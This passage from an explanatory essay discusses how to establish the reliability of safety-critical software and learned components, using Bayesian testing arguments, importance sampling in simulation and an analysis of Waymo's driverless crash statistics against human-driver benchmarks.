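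(n + 1) / (n + 2).

After 20 successes out of 20, the estimated chance that the next product meets its target is about 95 percent. The remaining 5 percent chance of a miss is far too high for an aircraft's flight controls. The calculation also assumes that the new project resembles the old ones, but there is no accepted measure of how similar two software projects are.

Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. He warns that developers who merely follow a standard may then miss chances to reduce risk.

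Defenders of process evidence can still point to aviation's excellent safety record. That record gives some reason to trust the way the industry develops software, though it doesn't prove that each program meets its target failure rate.

### Whether learned components can use the same escape

The same exemption is harder to justify for a learned component, which has a known error rate and no comparable service record in aviation.

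Nessler and colleagues want certification to rest on random tests of the finished model. They argue that training is too unpredictable for evidence about the training process to replace measurement. Small changes to the settings or the starting weights can produce very different models, though they say these models often perform about equally well overall. Evidence of a good process may therefore help predict a detector's average accuracy, but it is much less useful for predicting which images the detector will get wrong.

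Sifakis puts the required failure rate for safety-critical autonomous systems at around one failure per 100 million hours, and says that AI components alone cannot currently guarantee this. A level D function does not need such a low rate, though, and engineers do not need statistics for a compressed collision-avoidance table if they can check every entry.

Engineers can also require less reliability from the learned component. Littlewood and Strigini cite British nuclear guidance under which engineers may not assume that safety-critical software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands. A component with that target needs only 30,000 failure-free trials, but other safeguards must provide the rest of the protection. Engineers must also show that the component and its safeguards rarely fail together.

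Testing cannot easily show that versions fail independently either. Butler and Finelli describe three versions of a program that vote on each answer, each of which fails once in 100,000 hours. If the versions failed independently, two or more would fail together about three times in 10 billion hours. Suppose they actually failed together once in 10 million hours. A century of testing would probably reveal no joint failures, and engineers who then assumed independence would underestimate the failure rate by a factor of more than 300. When John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 separately written versions of a program on a million inputs, the versions failed together far more often than independence would predict.

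### Starting from a belief that engineers can defend

Testers may be able to draw a stronger conclusion from the same test if they also consider other evidence. In Bayesian statistics, they start with a prior, which expresses what they believe before the test, and update it with the results.

Without a strong prior, this changes little. Littlewood and Strigini show that an assessor who starts with no opinion and then watches a system run for t₀ hours without failing should expect it to survive another t hours with probability

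t₀ / (t₀ + t).

After a system runs for 1,000 hours without failure, the chance that it will run for another 1,000 without failure is 50 percent. A stronger prior belief that the system is reliable would raise that chance, but assessors who specify a complete prior may include assumptions they cannot justify.

Conservative Bayesian inference reduces that problem by asking assessors to state only the beliefs they can defend. Suppose they have studied a driverless car's design and earlier test results, and are 90 percent confident that its death rate is at most a tenth of the human rate. They make no claim about the other 10 percent. The method then fills in the missing details in the way that least favours the car. It assigns the 90 percent to a death rate of exactly a tenth of the human rate, and the other 10 percent to a rate just above the human one, because a car only slightly worse than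 human drivers is the hardest to detect through testing.

Let θ be the prior confidence, ε the rate for the good car and p the human rate. After n miles without a death, the confidence that the car is no worse than human drivers is at least

θe^(−εn) / (θe^(−εn) + (1 − θ)e^(−pn)).

With p at 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles and ε at a tenth of that, the results are:

| Confidence before the test | Miles without a death needed for 95% confidence |
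|---|---|
| 50% | 300 million |
| 80% | 159 million |
| 90% | 76 million |
| 95% | None |

An assessor who starts with 50 percent confidence needs slightly more than the original 275 million miles. One who starts at 90 percent needs little more than a quarter of the original figure, and one who starts at 95 percent needs no testing. The saving comes entirely from the assessor's prior confidence, so the authority has to examine the reasons for that confidence as carefully as the test results. An earlier version's record could supply some of those reasons, if the developer can show that it still applies after an update.

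Even a strong prior does not make the strictest aviation target testable. If assessors were 90 percent confident before testing that the failure rate was at most one in 10 billion hours, they would still need about 830 million failure-free hours, or 95,000 years, to reach 95 percent confidence that it was at most one in a billion hours.

### Making rare events common in a simulator

A simulator can run many cars at once and produce dangerous situations on demand. Engineers can save more time with importance sampling, which means oversampling dangerous conditions and then correcting the result for the oversampling, as in the earlier example of landings in haze.

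Suppose a car hits a pedestrian in 1 of every million encounters, and only when the pedestrian steps out very late, which happens in 1 of every 2,000. Engineers would need to observe about 96 collisions to estimate the collision rate to within 20 percent, as in Kalra and Paddock's calculation. That would take about 96 million encounters in ordinary simulated traffic.

The engineers therefore change the simulator so that half of all pedestrians step out late. This makes both late steps and collisions 1,000 times as frequent as before, so the engineers see about 96 collisions in 96,000 encounters. They count each collision as a thousandth of one, because its cause is 1,000 times too common in the simulator. The estimate is then 96 × 0.001 / 96,000, or one in a million, which is correct.

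As with the haze, the engineers have to know in advance which conditions matter. Suppose the detector also misses one pedestrian in a million for a reason unrelated to stepping out late. The true collision rate is then about two in a million. The altered simulation includes only 48,000 ordinary encounters, so it has about a 95 percent chance of containing none of these extra collisions. In that case, the engineers would report about half the true rate, with a misleadingly small margin of error.

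They also have to know how common the dangerous condition is in real traffic. If pedestrians step out late in 1 of 500 encounters rather than the estimated 1 in 2,000, collisions from this cause will be four times as frequent as predicted. The simulated images must also cause the same detector errors as real ones, which is hard to show for the rare cases that matter most. Nessler and colleagues accept synthetic samples and altered frequencies only if the tester gives a precise mathematical justification for the particular application.

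To study deaths directly, Waymo's researchers simulated fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, replacing one of the drivers with their own system. The system avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82 percent when it replaced the other driver. This is useful evidence about the mistakes people make, but it can't reveal fatal mistakes that only an automated car would make, because the sample contains only crashes between human drivers.

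### Predicting deaths from minor crashes

Deaths are rare on American roads. Injuries are about 70 times as common, and minor crashes are more common still. Developers would need only a few million miles to predict a new car's effect on deaths if they could assume that a car that reduced injuries by 80 percent would also reduce deaths by 80 percent.

This assumes that the ratio between minor and severe events stays the same when the driver changes. Waymo's results suggest that it may not. At human crash rates, its cars would have had about 18 crashes with any injury for each one with a serious injury or a death. They had about 61. Serious crashes fell even more than minor ones, but another system might not follow the same pattern. A car could avoid hundreds of parking scrapes and still, on rare occasions, fail to detect a stationary lorry at motorway speed.

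Engineers sometimes use near misses instead. They record how close the car came to colliding each time, fit a curve to the closest cases, and extend it to the point of contact. The curve is meaningful if collisions are more extreme near misses, as when a car brakes slightly too late. If the detector doesn't register a pedestrian at all, the car doesn't brake, and there may have been no series of close calls on earlier drives. Littlewood and Strigini made a similar point about ordinary software, which tends to fail on particular combinations of events rather than under gradually increasing stress. Minor events are therefore good early warnings, but they are weak evidence that severe ones will be rare.

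### What 271 million driverless miles show

Waymo's cars now provide the kind of operating evidence that did not exist when Kalra and Paddock wrote. Google's cars, the forerunners of Waymo's, had then driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode. By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area.

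Waymo compares its crashes with the number expected of human drivers over the same distance. The human rates come from police reports and traffic data for the counties where it operates, and cover passenger vehicles on streets other than freeways. Because crashes are more common in dense districts, Waymo weights the human rates toward the areas where its cars drive most. It also raises the human rate for injury crashes to allow for the estimated 32 percent that are not reported to the police. For its own cars, it counts every crash in which the car hit something or was hit, regardless of fault, unless the car was legally parked.

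Waymo publishes the percentage reductions and the number of crashes avoided, which together give approximate totals. The intervals below are calculated from those totals, with the human rates taken as exact.

| Outcome | Expected at human rates | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
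| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |

Chance is therefore very unlikely to explain the difference. Errors in the human rates are a bigger concern, because the intervals do not account for them, but a plausible error would not reverse the result. Even if people reported every injury crash and the human rate needed no correction for underreporting, Waymo's reduction would still be about 74 percent. The count of three serious crashes is less certain, because Waymo classifies them from police reports and marks a case as "unknown" when it has not obtained the report.

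### Independent checks and objections

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, made its own comparison in *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). The researchers took the automated cars' crashes from federal reports and the human drivers' crashes from state police databases. The federal reports include minor scrapes that most drivers would never mention to the police, because companies have had to report them. To make the two sources comparable, the researchers judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police. They concluded that this was so for only about 22 percent of the 736 crashes on public roads with the automation switched on.

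IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that the cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles, a rate 68 percent below that of human drivers. With 64 crashes, the uncertainty from chance alone puts that reduction between roughly 59 and 75 percent. Injury crashes were 81 percent less frequent, which is close to Waymo's own figure.

The two studies agree less well on individual cities. IIHS found 76 percent fewer crashes in Phoenix and 71 percent fewer in Los Angeles, but only 35 percent fewer in San Francisco, and 4 percent more in Austin, where the sample was small. Waymo reports its largest reduction in injury crashes, 90 percent, in San Francisco. The studies count different kinds of crash, and Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that inconsistent police reporting may explain the low San Francisco figure. Waymo's result there also depends heavily on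 its benchmark. Its cars have similar injury-crash rates in San Francisco and Los Angeles (0.67 and 0.86 per million miles), but it puts the human rate at 6.71 in San Francisco and 2.49 in Los Angeles.

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) objects that robotaxis often drive empty, so fewer people are on board to be hurt. Waymo replies that its figures include people outside the car and that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside. Since airbag crashes fell about as much as injury crashes, empty seats probably explain only a small part of the difference.

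Streetsblog USA objects that the average human driver is too low a standard. That average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones, whereas the new UN rules require an automated car to be at least as safe as a competent and careful driver. Waymo cannot calculate a crash rate for careful drivers because nobody records how many miles they drive. But it has worked with the reinsurer Swiss Re to compare insurance claims over 25 million miles. Its cars had 90 percent fewer injury claims than human-driven cars from the 2018 to 2021 model years. Using only those model years removes part of Waymo's advantage from having newer cars, although the human drivers still include careless ones.

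IIHS also criticizes the reporting system. Companies have to report crashes but not mileage, and only Waymo publishes its driverless miles, so outsiders can't calculate the other companies' crash rates. Even the independent study of Waymo relies on the company's own mileage figures.

### Deaths, new cities and new versions

There is strong evidence that Waymo's service has had fewer injury crashes than average human drivers on the streets where it has operated. This record reflects the complete service, including the remote staff who help cars in unusual situations. It does not measure how often the detector errs or whether the cars obey every traffic law. A fleet can have an excellent injury record and still face recalls, because a car that passes a stopped school bus without hitting anyone does not add to the crash count.

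Waymo says it has not driven enough to detect a statistically significant difference in deaths, and it does not publish a separate comparison for them. At the national rate that Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would have caused about three deaths in 271 million miles. Even with no deaths, that distance would fall slightly short of the 275 million miles that the failure-free test requires. The national rate is also a poor match because it includes freeways, country roads and motorcycles.

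The results are somewhat more encouraging for new cities. Waymo reports large reductions in injury crashes in all five areas, so a similar result in another warm American city would not be surprising. However, none of the five gets much snow, and the comparison leaves out freeways, where human drivers have 22 percent of their police-reported crashes, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. The existing miles give reason for optimism about service in snowy cities or on freeways, but they don't directly measure its safety there.

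Waymo's total mileage combines many releases of its software and hardware. Waymo says it combines them because smaller groups would make the statistics weaker and recent releases already account for most of the miles. That is reasonable for measuring how the service has performed so far, but a new release could contain a fault that none of the earlier ones had, and the old miles would not reveal it.

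Waymo could check some outcomes for each release quickly. At human rates, its cars would have a serious crash about once every 4.7 million miles, so 14 million miles without one would show with 95 percent confidence that a new version has fewer serious crashes than human drivers do. The fleet was driving more than 4 million miles a week earlier in 2026, and could cover that distance in about three and a half weeks. The equivalent test for deaths, using the national rate, would take about 16 months. Waymo would have to keep the same version in service throughout and delay any fixes that changed how the cars drive.

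Both tests would take place with passengers on board and other people on the street. Waymo uses simulation, other tests and a safety case to decide whether a new version is safe enough to release. It uses its crash statistics only afterward, to check whether that decision was right.
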